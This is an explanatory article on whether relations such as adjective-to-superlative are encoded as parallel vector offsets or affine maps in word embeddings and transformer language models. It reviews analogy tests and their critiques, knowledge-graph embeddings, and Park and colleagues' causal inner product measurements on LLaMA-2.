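# Relational linearity in language models: why easy-to-easiest runs parallel to lucky-to-luckiest

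## The observation, and what "linear" can mean

Language models compute with vectors, which are usually lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A model has vectors for the words it can read and write, and training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text well. In many models, training also produces a pattern that nobody built in. Subtracting the vector for "easy" from the vector for "easiest" gives a vector that points in roughly the same direction as the one from subtracting "lucky" from "luckiest". It looks as if adding the same vector to any adjective's vector would give the vector for its superlative.

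The superlative is one relation among many. "Easy", "has the superlative", "easiest" has the same three parts as "France", "has the capital", "Paris": a subject, a relation and an object. Relational linearity means that, for a given relation, a single simple map takes each subject's vector to a vector from which the model predicts the object. Researchers can measure whether this holds for a given model and relation, but they use "linear" in several senses, and measuring one does not always settle the others.

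*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical study of why linear patterns are so common in language models, opens with the example of "easy" to "easiest" and "lucky" to "luckiest". The same four words appeared earlier in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), in the "Superlative" row of a table illustrating a new test. The group, at Google, had found an efficient way to compute word vectors, now called word2vec, and wanted to evaluate the results. They listed word pairs by hand for 14 relations, five of meaning, such as that between Athens and Greece, and nine of grammar. They then combined the pairs into 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. One question is which word relates to "lucky" as "easiest" relates to "easy". To answer it, they computed vector(easiest) − vector(easy)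 + vector(lucky) and picked the word whose vector was closest to the result, excluding the three words in the question.

So the row is a test question, and it doesn't give the angle between any vectors. The procedure succeeds whenever "luckiest" is the nearest remaining word, which can happen even if the two differences are only loosely aligned. Strictly, two vectors are parallel when one is a non-zero multiple of the other. Measured vectors almost never meet this standard, so researchers report the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions.

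### Which vectors, and what their differences do

"The vector for easy" can mean several things. Mikolov and colleagues worked with static word vectors, one per word and the same in every sentence. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. After each layer, it has a vector called a hidden state at each token position. The hidden state changes from layer to layer and depends on the preceding text, so "easy" has a different one in "an easy exam" than in "take it easy". The transformer also has a fixed output vector for each token, called an unembedding, which it uses to score that token as the next one. The superlative observation could hold for any one of these kinds of vector and fail for the others.

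For output vectors there is an exact link between the geometry and what the model predicts. The probability of the next token is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where x is the text so far, y is a candidate token, f(x) is the final hidden state at the last position and g(y) is the output vector of y. The dot stands for the dot product: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. Z(x) is the sum of the same exponentials over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Marconato and colleagues show that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for text generators, fit this form.

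Now compare two candidates for the same text. Dividing the probability of "easiest" by that of "easy" cancels Z(x), and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(easiest | x) / p(easy | x)] = f(x)·(g(easiest) − g(easy))

The left side is the log-odds of the two words. The right side is the dot product of f(x) with the offset, which is the object's vector minus the subject's vector. For example, let f(x) = (1, 2), g(easy) = (0.5, 0.5) and g(easiest) = (0.5, 1.5). The scores are 1.5 and 3.5, the offset is (0, 1), and its product with f(x) is 2. Since e² is about 7.4, the model gives "easiest" odds of 7.4 to 1 over "easy". A product of 0 would make the two words equally likely, and −2 would give "easy" odds of 7.4 to 1 over "easiest".

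Suppose the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" is parallel to this one, say (0, 1.5). The same text then gives log-odds of 3, or about 20 to 1, and every text gives the lucky pair log-odds exactly 1.5 times those of the easy pair. A text like "Of all the exams I sat, this was the" raises both, and "The exam was quite" lowers both. Saying that offsets between output vectors are parallel is therefore a strong claim about behaviour, because it covers every text the model could read. When the offsets are only roughly parallel, the ratio can vary from text to text. The cosine alone does not determine by how much, because a small non-parallel component can still matter if hidden states are large in that direction.

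Only differences between output vectors affect the model's probabilities. Adding the same vector to every g(y) multiplies each exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, so no probability changes. Marconato and colleagues therefore measure every output vector from a reference token. Adding a shared vector can change the angle between g(easy) and g(lucky), but it leaves the offsets between output vectors unchanged.

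However, the formula scores tokens, and if a model's tokenizer splits "luckiest" into two tokens, the word has no single output vector. Mikolov and colleagues had a milder version of this problem and left multi-word names such as New York out of their test. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) handles the problem by comparing only the first token of the object.

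### Parallel offsets, one affine map, a linear probe

If s is the vector of a subject and o is the vector of its object, the superlative observation is the claim that the offset o − s points in the same direction for every pair in the relation. In a stricter form, the offsets also have the same length, so o = s + b for every pair, where b is a constant vector.

A looser idea is that one affine map serves the whole relation. An affine map multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector:

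o ≈ Ws + b

with the same W and b for every subject. The matrix can rotate, stretch or flatten the space before b shifts it. For "plays the instrument", a single W and b would have to take Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch to the tuba. Hernandez and colleagues look for maps of this kind in transformers, with s a hidden state from an intermediate layer and o a hidden state from the last one.

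A constant offset is the special case in which W is the identity matrix I, the matrix that leaves every vector as it is, because Is + b = s + b. The reverse does not hold. Under a general affine map the offset is

o − s = (W − I)s + b

and this changes with the subject, unless W happens to leave the differences between subjects alone. Parallel offsets of unequal length are an awkward case in between. No constant b fits both (0, 1) and (0, 1.5), and an affine map fits a long list of such pairs only if the length itself varies with s in an affine way.

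The extra freedom of the matrix makes a good fit weaker evidence. In a space of d dimensions, some affine map will fit d + 1 pairs exactly, whatever the objects are, as long as the subjects are in general position (no subject lies in the flat space through the others). With thousands of dimensions and a hundred word pairs, one could shuffle the superlatives at random and still find a W and b that fit perfectly. A good fit on those pairs is therefore no evidence, and the map has to be tested on subjects that were not used to fit it. With a constant offset, a single pair already fixes all of b, so it is more surprising if the same offset works on new pairs.

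Other studies use "linear" in another sense, calling a property linear if a linear probe can read it off. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. It computes w·h + c for a hidden state h, with the same w and c for all inputs, and answers yes if the result is positive. Training it means looking for a flat boundary with the yes cases on one side. Marconato and colleagues give the example of the question "Is the text written in English?", where such a boundary separates the texts for which the model would answer "yes" from those for which it would answer "no".

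A shared affine map also gives us linear probes. If the model predicts the object from Ws + b, then the log-odds between two candidate objects y₁ and y₂ are (Ws + b)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)). This is a weighted sum of the coordinates of s plus a constant, which is what a linear probe computes. Recovering the map from a probe is harder, since a probe that separates European countries from the rest doesn't help find the vector for Paris.

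### Seven weekdays and one rotation

A two-dimensional example shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose the seven weekdays sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at about 51 degrees, and so on. (Researchers have found weekday circles in real language models too.) "Next day" is then a rotation by 360/7, or about 51 degrees, given by the matrix with rows (0.62, −0.78) and (0.78, 0.62). This matrix takes Monday, at (1, 0), to Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), and Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43). It works for all seven days without error.

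The offsets point in very different directions, even though the relation is the same. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). The angle between them is about 154 degrees (cosine −0.90), so they are nearly opposite.

| | Monday to Tuesday | Thursday to Friday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | (1, 0) | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Object | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.90, −0.43) |
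| Offset | (−0.38, 0.78) | (0, −0.87) |
| Rotation that fits | 51 degrees | 51 degrees |

No constant offset works for all seven days. The seven steps form a closed figure, so they add up to zero. Their average, which is also the best constant offset by squared error, is therefore the zero vector, and adding it leaves every day unchanged. Adding Monday's step to every day and taking the nearest weekday as the answer does slightly better. This gives the right answer for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, leaves Wednesday and Thursday unchanged, and moves Friday and Saturday back a day. A constant offset fails because seven applications of "next day" lead back to the start, whereas seven applications of an offset b add 7b, which is zero only when b is zero.

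A linear probe can separate some groups of days on the same circle but not others. A straight line can divide Saturday and Sunday from the working days because they are adjacent, but none can divide Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday from the other four days, because the two groups alternate around the circle.

### Paccanaro and Hinton's linear relational embedding

The idea of giving each relation its own matrix is older than word2vec. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) set out to fill in missing facts in data made of triplets such as (Colin, aunt, Jennifer). Each entity gets a vector, each relation gets a square matrix, and a relation is applied to an entity by multiplying the matrix by the vector. For a triplet (a, R, b), the product Ra should be closer to b than to any other entity's vector. Hernandez and colleagues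 use the affine version, which also adds a vector to the product.

The entity vectors and the matrices both start from arbitrary values, and training has to find them together. The obvious objective, making the squared distance between Ra and b as small as possible over all triplets, fails at once. If every vector shrinks to zero, the distances are all zero too, and the solution is perfect and useless. Paccanaro and Hinton instead treat Ra as a noisy copy of some entity's vector and maximise the probability that it is a copy of the right one:

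P(b | Ra) = exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²)

where the sum runs over the vectors v of all entities. Training raises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The denominator punishes a solution in which the wrong entities are near as well, and this keeps the vectors apart. Where a question has several right answers, each one gets a proportionally smaller weight.

This closely resembles the next-token formula. Expanding the square gives ‖Ra‖² − 2Ra·v + ‖v‖². The term ‖Ra‖² is the same for every candidate, so it cancels, leaving a score of 2Ra·v − ‖v‖². If all entity vectors have the same length, ‖v‖² cancels too, leaving a dot product inside an exponential, with 2Ra in place of f(x) and v in place of g(y).

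Paccanaro and Hinton first tried the method on arithmetic that wraps around at ten, which is like the weekday problem with ten days instead of seven. The numbers 0 to 9 and nine operations from −4 to +4 yield 90 triplets. After training on 70 of them in two dimensions, the system completed all 90. The numbers lay around a circle at intervals of about 36 degrees, and the matrices were close to rotations with a common stretch. The numbers were not in their usual order, since "+3" was the 36-degree step and "+1" was a turn of about 108 degrees the other way. Any other order consistent with the operations would have worked as well.

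The better-known experiment uses family trees, a task Hinton devised in 1986 for an earlier neural network. Two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, have trees of the same shape, and twelve relations such as "father" and "niece" give 112 triplets. Linear relational embedding learned all 112 with three-dimensional vectors, and it still completed every one when 12 were held out of training. In one test, the held-out triplets included both of Colin's aunts, Jennifer and Margaret. The system named them correctly, which required learning the meaning of "aunt" and the three people's places in the tree from other triplets. Paccanaro and Hinton report that the networks of Hinton (1986) and O'Reilly (1996) typically made one or two errors with only four triplets held out.

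In a follow-up, *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) gradually weakened the denominator during training. The denominator kept the vectors from collapsing early on, and by the end the system was minimising just the squared distance. With this change, it could generally complete all 112 triplets after training on 84. They also added a way to answer "don't know", because some questions have no answer in the tree. For example, Christopher belongs to the oldest generation, so his father is not in it.

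A probe could also read nationality from the learned vectors. In the three-dimensional solution, a flat boundary separates the English from the Italians, though no triplet mentions nationality. In a two-dimensional run with six simplified relations, the sign of one coordinate gave the nationality and the other coordinate ranked people by generation. Two dimensions were too few, however. Christopher and his wife Penelope got identical vectors, so each was represented as their own spouse, and 14 of the 112 answers were wrong.

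On a real family tree with 49 people and 644 triplets, most of the generalisation errors came from the system treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which made men their own brothers. Applying a matrix for "parent" and then one for "son" leads to the man himself as well as his brothers, and nothing in the multiplication excludes him. Paccanaro and Hinton note in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* that the data doesn't include this restriction either.

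These results establish less about language models than the shared name might suggest. Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors specifically to make relations linear, on small and very regular worlds (each English relative has an Italian counterpart). Their experiments show that matrices can hold a set of relations and generalise from it. A transformer is trained to predict text, so whether anything similar develops inside one has to be tested separately.

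### Offsets in knowledge graphs, and subjects with many objects

*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) deliberately tested the constant offset on knowledge graphs, which are large databases of subject-relation-object triplets. It introduced TransE, a model that gives each relation one vector and trains the entity vectors so that subject plus relation lands near the object. Bordes and colleagues chose offsets mainly because they suit hierarchies, where each level can sit one step below the last, and secondarily because of the regularities in Mikolov's word vectors.

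TransE is less expressive than a matrix model, which, as Bordes and colleagues point out, can reproduce any offset if given one extra coordinate fixed at 1. TransE still beat Structured Embeddings, a model with two matrices per relation. On a set of facts from the database Freebase, TransE ranked the right entity among its top ten candidates 47.1% of the time, compared with 39.8% for Structured Embeddings, and it used 0.81 million parameters rather than 7.47 million. Bordes and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger model being harder to train. A more general map therefore doesn't necessarily describe a relation better, even when it includes the simpler map as a special case.

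Still, some relations do not suit an offset. Colin's aunts are Jennifer and Margaret, so Colin + b would have to equal both, which would make them the same vector. The model could not then represent both of their husbands, Charles and Arthur, because adding one "husband" offset to one vector gives only one result. The more objects a subject has, the more entities such a model pushes together.

Matrices share this limitation, though people often present it as a defect of offsets. R times Colin is also a single point, and Paccanaro and Hinton note that it could equal every right answer only if the right answers all had the same vector. But the right answers can be the nearest candidates without equalling the product. In their 2000 solution, the product of "aunt" and Colin lay at a distance of 1.61 from Jennifer and 1.65 from Margaret, with the next person at 3.06, so the two aunts ranked first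 and still had separate vectors. *Drug Repurposing for COVID-19 via Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) says that TransE can model only one-to-one relations, which is likewise true of exact fits but too strong for rankings. A next-token model is even less constrained, because two tokens tie whenever f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) is zero, which only requires the difference between their output vectors to be at right angles to f(x).

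Matrices have an advantage over offsets when many subjects share one object. Adding b to two trumpeters' different vectors leaves them just as far apart, whereas a matrix can flatten the direction in which they differ and send both to "trumpet". Offsets handle symmetric relations even less well. If marriage takes s to o and o back to s, then 2b = 0, and Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) observe in *RotatE* that the relation's vector shrinks to zero, which pulls the spouses' vectors together. Their model replaces the offset with rotations, as in the weekday example, and can represent marriage as a half-turn. However, *Node Classification Meets Link Prediction on Knowledge Graphs* (2021) lists one-to-many relations among the limits that RotatE shares with TransE.

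Superlatives avoid almost all of these problems. An adjective normally has one superlative, two adjectives rarely share one, and the relation is neither symmetric nor cyclic. A constant offset is therefore more likely to work for superlatives than for most factual relations.

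## Measurements on word vectors and output vectors

The direct way to check the superlative observation is to take one vector for each word, subtract within each pair, and compare the directions of the offsets. Most early studies instead counted correct answers to analogy questions like the one about "lucky". Critics later showed that a correct answer implies little about the offsets.

### The analogy procedure and its scores

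For the question about "lucky", the procedure adds the offset from "easy" to "easiest" to the vector for "lucky". The answer is the word whose vector is closest to the result by cosine, excluding the three words in the question. Mikolov and colleagues accepted only the exact word and counted synonyms as mistakes. Their vocabulary had a million words, so random guessing would have scored almost zero. Their best vectors came from skip-gram, a model that learns word vectors by predicting nearby words. With 1,000 dimensions and six billion words of news text for training, these vectors scored 66.1% on questions about meaning and 65.1% on questions about grammar. Vectors from an older recurrent network, with 640 dimensions and much less training text, scored 8.6% and 36.5%.

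The grammar score covers nine relations, and Mikolov and colleagues gave no figure for superlatives alone. They found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. One would expect this if each offset consists of a shared direction plus a large part specific to the pair, because averaging keeps the shared direction and shrinks the rest.

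Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) pointed out in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* that Google's test set is also unbalanced. Two of its five relations of meaning match capitals with countries, and these two supply 56.7% of the questions about meaning. Gladkova and colleagues built a replacement, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each. It has ten relations each for inflection (grammatical forms of a word, such as the superlative), derivation (new words made from old ones, such as "unable" from "able"), word meaning (such as synonyms and opposites) and world knowledge (such as capitals and animal sounds).

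BATS was much harder than Google's questions. Gladkova and colleagues trained vectors with GloVe, which fits word vectors to counts of which words occur together. These vectors scored 80.4% on Google's questions and 28.5% on BATS. They published results for each relation using another kind of vector, which they made by compressing a table of co-occurrence counts. The table below gives accuracies for these vectors when the counts include neighbours up to three words away.

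| Type of relation | Average of ten relations | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | 45% | regular plurals 71%, comparatives 61%, superlatives 57% |
| Derivation | 10% | create/recreate 24%, able/unable 13%, life/lifeless 0% |
| Word meaning | 11% | up/down 33%, sofa/couch 16%, player/team 0% |
| World knowledge | 20% | capitals 77%, country and language 28%, animal and shelter 0% |

Superlatives score far above the average relation, and capitals score highest of all 40. But regular spelling doesn't guarantee a high score. Adding "un-" to the front of an adjective is at least as regular as adding "-est" to the end, yet accuracy on the "un-" questions was only 13%. Scores also depend on how the vectors are made. When Gladkova and colleagues counted neighbours up to eight words away, accuracy on superlatives fell from 57% to 25%, while accuracy on capitals fell only from 77% to 69%.

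### What the nearest neighbour achieves alone

Gladkova and colleagues describe a typical mistake. When they used word vectors to find what relates to "potato" as "red" relates to "cherry", the result was "potatoes" instead of "brown". The target had stayed close to "potato", and the nearest permitted word was its plural. When the question is about plurals, the same tendency produces the right answer, but only because the plural is the nearest permitted word.

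In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) measured how often this happens by removing parts of the procedure and repeating the test on Google's questions. When Linzen allowed the question's own words as answers, the top answer was the start word ("lucky" in our example) in 93% of cases and the second word of the example pair ("easiest") in another 5%. So the arithmetic almost never gives the right answer without the rule that excludes the question's words.

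Linzen then kept this rule but ignored the example pair, answering with the nearest neighbour of the start word, which was right for 70% of the plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right for 45% of them. Across all 14 relations, the full procedure scored 60% in one of Linzen's three sets of vectors, and the nearest neighbour alone scored 24%. The shortcuts did poorly on superlatives, so success on those does need the example pair.

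A small example shows how the test can succeed with offsets that are far from parallel. Let easy = (4, 1), easiest = (4, 2), lucky = (1, 4) and luckiest = (2, 4). The offset from "easy" to "easiest" is (0, 1), and the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" is (1, 0). These are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The target is (1, 4) + (0, 1) = (1, 5). With two more words in the vocabulary, the candidates rank as follows:

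| Word | Vector | Cosine with the target | Permitted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lucky | (1, 4) | 0.999 | no |
| luckiest | (2, 4) | 0.965 | yes |
| funniest | (3, 4) | 0.902 | yes |
| funny | (3, 3) | 0.832 | yes |
| easiest | (4, 2) | 0.614 | no |
| easy | (4, 1) | 0.428 | no |

The procedure correctly returns "luckiest", although the offset it used pointed in the wrong direction. It does so because "luckiest" was already the nearest neighbour of "lucky". Subtracting the offset gives the target (1, 3), and "luckiest" is still the nearest word, with a cosine of 0.990 against 0.949 for "funniest".

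Linzen also reversed the questions. If one offset leads from every capital to its country, the same offset with its sign reversed should lead back, and accuracy should stay about the same. It fell by 11 percentage points on average. For well-known capitals, accuracy was 90% from capital to country but 53% from country to capital. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69% to 17%. The drop for cities is less surprising, because many cities share a state and a constant offset suits such relations badly. This doesn't explain the drop for capitals. Across relations, the change in accuracy also correlated with the change in the nearest-neighbour score, at 0.72. Much of the test result therefore reflects how crowded the start word's neighbourhood is.

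### Measuring parallelism itself

None of this shows that the offsets are not parallel. A bad test can still have a true conclusion, and Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, set out to separate the two. They began by splitting the score of the correct answer into parts. Write p for the offset from "easy" to "easiest" and q for the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest". Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score is

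(lucky + p)·luckiest = lucky·luckiest + p·q + p·lucky

The first term measures how similar "lucky" and "luckiest" are. The second measures whether the offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to measure. The third is the same for every candidate. In the example above, the terms are 18, 0 and 4. In real word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the first term is the largest and the second is positive but almost always smaller. They also cite Rogers, Drozd and Li, who found in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (2017) that accuracy on the test rises with the similarity of the two words in a pair.

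The same algebra explains why the start word usually wins when it is allowed as an answer. For vectors of length 1, "luckiest" beats "lucky" if (lucky + p)·q is positive. Since lucky·q equals minus half the squared length of q, p·q has to be larger than half the squared length of q. If the two offsets are equally long, this requires a cosine above 0.5, or an angle below 60 degrees, however long they are. The offsets usually differ too much in direction to meet this condition. Rogers and colleagues, and Schluter in *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat* (2018), had suggested that the offsets might instead be too short to move the target away from the start word, but Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves.

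Fournier and colleagues measured how much the offsets in a relation differ in direction by taking the mean cosine between every two of them. For inflection, the mean in word2vec vectors is 0.295, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. This is closer to a right angle than to parallel, but the mean cosine is still well above the zero found for pairs of entirely random words.

However, a positive mean alone doesn't show that the vectors encode the relation. Schluter had raised the possibility that training just gathers words of one class in one region. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, every line from a country to a capital runs in roughly the same direction, including the line from France to Beijing. So Fournier and colleagues also shuffled the objects within each relation, which keeps the classes but breaks the pairing. Their pairing consistency score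 is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than one between two shuffled offsets. A score of 0.5 means that the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones.

| Type of relation | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
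| World knowledge | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection passes this stricter test. The true offsets are much more parallel than the shuffled ones, and neither the closeness of "lucky" to "luckiest" nor the grouping of superlatives in one region explains this. World knowledge barely passes. Most of its parallelism remains when countries are paired with the wrong capitals, such as France with Beijing, so the offsets mainly distinguish countries from capitals and contain only a little information about which capital belongs to which country.

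Another method of answering analogy questions points to the same difference between inflection and world knowledge. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, looked for a word that is close to the start word and that a classifier assigns to the right class, without using an offset. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024) compares this method with the offset procedure on BATS, using vectors from LLaMA-2-7B and two commercial embedding models. The classifier method did better on world knowledge for all three models (40.4% against 11.8% for Google's PaLM-Gecko) but worse on inflection for two of the three (60.6% against 76.1% for OpenAI's ada-002). An offset therefore seems to add something beyond closeness and class membership for grammatical forms, but much less for facts.

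For inflection, the 2013 claim holds only in a weaker form, in which offsets share a direction but vary a lot around it. Suppose each offset is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its word pair, and that the specific parts of different pairs are unrelated. A mean cosine of 0.295 then means that about 30% of an offset's squared length lies along the shared direction and about 70% is specific to the pair. Under these assumptions, adding the offset from "easy" to "easiest" also adds a lot of information about "easy" that has nothing to do with superlatives. That would explain why averaging ten pairs helps and why the literal arithmetic fails.

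These figures are averages over ten kinds of inflection, including the superlative, and they vary between sets of vectors. Numberbatch, which draws on a hand-built knowledge graph as well as text, reached a pairing consistency of 0.924 on inflection. Fournier and colleagues also tested two transformers, using the fixed vector that each assigns to a token before any sentence context is added. BERT's token vectors scored 0.821 on inflection, close to word2vec. GPT-2's scored only 0.651, although they did better than word2vec on derivation (0.732). GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors for input and output, so its scores describe output vectors too. But one question must be settled before any cosine between output vectors can be trusted.

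### Why cosines between output vectors are arbitrary

In a transformer, output vectors affect the predictions only through their dot products with hidden states. Take an invertible matrix A, which is one whose effect another matrix can undo. Multiply every output vector g by A, and every final hidden state f by the inverse of A's transpose. The dot products stay the same:

(A⁻ᵀf)·(Ag) = f·g

Every next-token probability therefore stays the same too. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities. So the objective has the same value for each version of the vectors, even though the angles between vectors can be completely different from one version to another.

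Suppose two offsets in a two-dimensional model are u = (3, 1) and v = (3, −1). Their cosine is 0.8, which puts them about 37 degrees apart. If we triple the second coordinate of every output vector and divide the second coordinate of every hidden state by three, the offsets become (3, 3) and (3, −3), which are at right angles. A hidden state (1, 6) becomes (1, 2), and its dot products with the two offsets, which are the log-odds of the two word pairs, are 9 and −3 both before and after. The two models give the same output probabilities even though the angle between their offsets is different.

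Exactly parallel offsets do not have this problem, because an offset that is 1.5 times another is still 1.5 times the other after multiplication by A. (Whether a model's predictions can force offsets to be parallel is a separate, theoretical question.) But measured offsets are only roughly parallel, and how close they are to parallel depends on how one chooses to measure angles. The same choice arises in principle for skip-gram vectors, because that model also works through dot products, so the cosines of Fournier and colleagues also depend on a convention.

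*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises the point by treating the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions, as a family of hypotheses. These differ in which sets of vectors they count as the same representation.

### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, which can be used to compute lengths and angles. The dot product is the most familiar. Others have the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives more weight to some directions than others. Park and colleagues look for an M that fits the meanings of words.

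Their criterion uses pairs of concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Male/female and English/French are an example, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be changed in both ways at once. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular.

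Finding such an M by listing concepts is hopeless, because one would need thousands of them and a reliable direction for each. Park and colleagues make an assumption instead. If you draw a token at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, this tells you very little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. More precisely, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. They show that this ties M to the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies from token to token and how the coordinates vary together. Their estimate is

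⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v

Inverting the covariance matrix gives less weight to directions in which the vocabulary is widely spread and more to directions in which it is narrow. In the example with two offsets, suppose the first coordinate has variance 9 across the vocabulary, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is then 9/9 − 1/1 = 0. In the rescaled model, both variances are 9, and the product of (3, 3) and (3, −3) is 9/9 − 9/9 = 0. The offsets are therefore at right angles in both models. They would remain so after any other change of this kind, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors.

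Requiring right angles makes the choice of M less arbitrary but doesn't determine it completely. It leaves one free number per dimension, or 4,096 in the model that Park and colleagues studied. They set these numbers to 1, which gives the formula above, and acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring this choice.

### Twenty-seven kinds of word pair in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their approach on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts. Most are BATS relations, including the comparative, the superlative, plurals, and several verb forms. The others include translations between European languages and pairings of common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible".

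Only words that are single tokens have an output vector, and this removes most of the data. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and lacks even "princess", which the tokenizer splits into "prin" and "cess". BATS offers 50 pairs for each relation, but Park and colleagues could use only 19 comparatives, 15 countries with their capitals and 9 superlatives, including the pair "bad" and "worst". Rarer forms like "luckiest" are the most likely to be excluded, so the sample consists mainly of very common adjectives. Discarding split words also leaves some noise, because a single token can have unrelated uses. For example, LLaMA-2 uses the same token, and so the same output vector, for the French word "est" and the start of "estuary".

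*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) lists the restriction to single-token pairs as one of the method's main limitations. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) extends the approach to multi-token words.

For each concept, Park and colleagues took the average of the offsets as its direction and measured how far each offset extends along it, leaving the pair being measured out of the average. This matters a lot with nine superlatives, because a formula from Fournier and colleagues implies that nine unrelated offsets would have a mean cosine of about 0.33 with their own average, since each one is part of it. For comparison, Park and colleagues also measured the difference between the two tokens in each of 100,000 random pairs along the same direction.

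The true pairs extended substantially further along their concept's direction than random pairs did, including for the comparative, the superlative, and countries and capitals. The one clear failure was the relation between a thing and its part, for which Park and colleagues had 13 pairs, such as "bus" and "seats". They call it the only exception in the main text, but refer to "some concepts" in the appendix. The failure is not very surprising, since a bus also has wheels and doors, and theatres also have seats. Similar relations, such as synonyms and opposites, do badly in static vectors too.

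These results are weaker evidence than they may look, for two reasons. First, they are histograms of distances along a direction, without a cosine for each concept. An offset can extend far along the shared direction and still have most of its length in other directions, so the histograms don't show how close to parallel the superlative offsets are.

Using random pairs as the comparison is the more serious limitation. In the word2vec measurements, random pairs had a mean cosine of zero, and countries paired with the wrong capitals would have beaten them easily. Superlatives could therefore pass this test if they all lay in one region of LLaMA-2's vector space, whichever adjectives they belong to. For example, things and their colours, such as "ant" and "black", did much better than random pairs in LLaMA-2, but the colours are a small group of words, so any offset from a thing to a colour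 ends in the same region. In the BATS results above, the offset procedure answered only 18% of the colour questions correctly. Ruling out this explanation for superlatives would require comparing the offset from "bad" to "worst" with offsets to the wrong superlatives, as Fournier and colleagues did for static vectors.

Park and colleagues also ran a check on text instead of word pairs. They computed the dot product of the direction from French words to Spanish words with hidden states from French and Spanish Wikipedia. This dot product separated the two languages, although no classifier had been trained on the text. The male/female direction did not separate them. So at least for languages, a direction computed only from output vectors also reflects a difference between contexts.

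### Right angles and newer models

Park and colleagues also compared the directions of different concepts. Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles to each other. The exceptions were groups of related concepts, such as the ten concerning verbs and the four language pairs. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product gave similar results in LLaMA-2, but with some errors. For example, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, the ordinary dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings at all, while the causal inner product still did. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output. GPT-2 does too, which may partly explain its low scores in the measurements of Fournier and colleagues, who used ordinary cosines.

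*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the right angles appear practically everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict them. This is plausible because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so concepts will look unrelated unless something makes their directions similar. A right angle between "superlative" and "French to Spanish" is therefore weak evidence for the causal inner product. This problem doesn't apply to parallel offsets, because in so many dimensions, offsets from different adjectives are very unlikely to line up by chance, even to the modest degree that researchers have measured.

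Most later work no longer uses word pairs. A follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studies properties without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. It uses Gemma and LLaMA-3 and covers more than 900 concepts, but these come from the hierarchy of WordNet, a dictionary database, and provide little evidence about "easy" and "easiest". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) does reuse the 27 lists of pairs, to compare offsets with the weights of linear classifiers.

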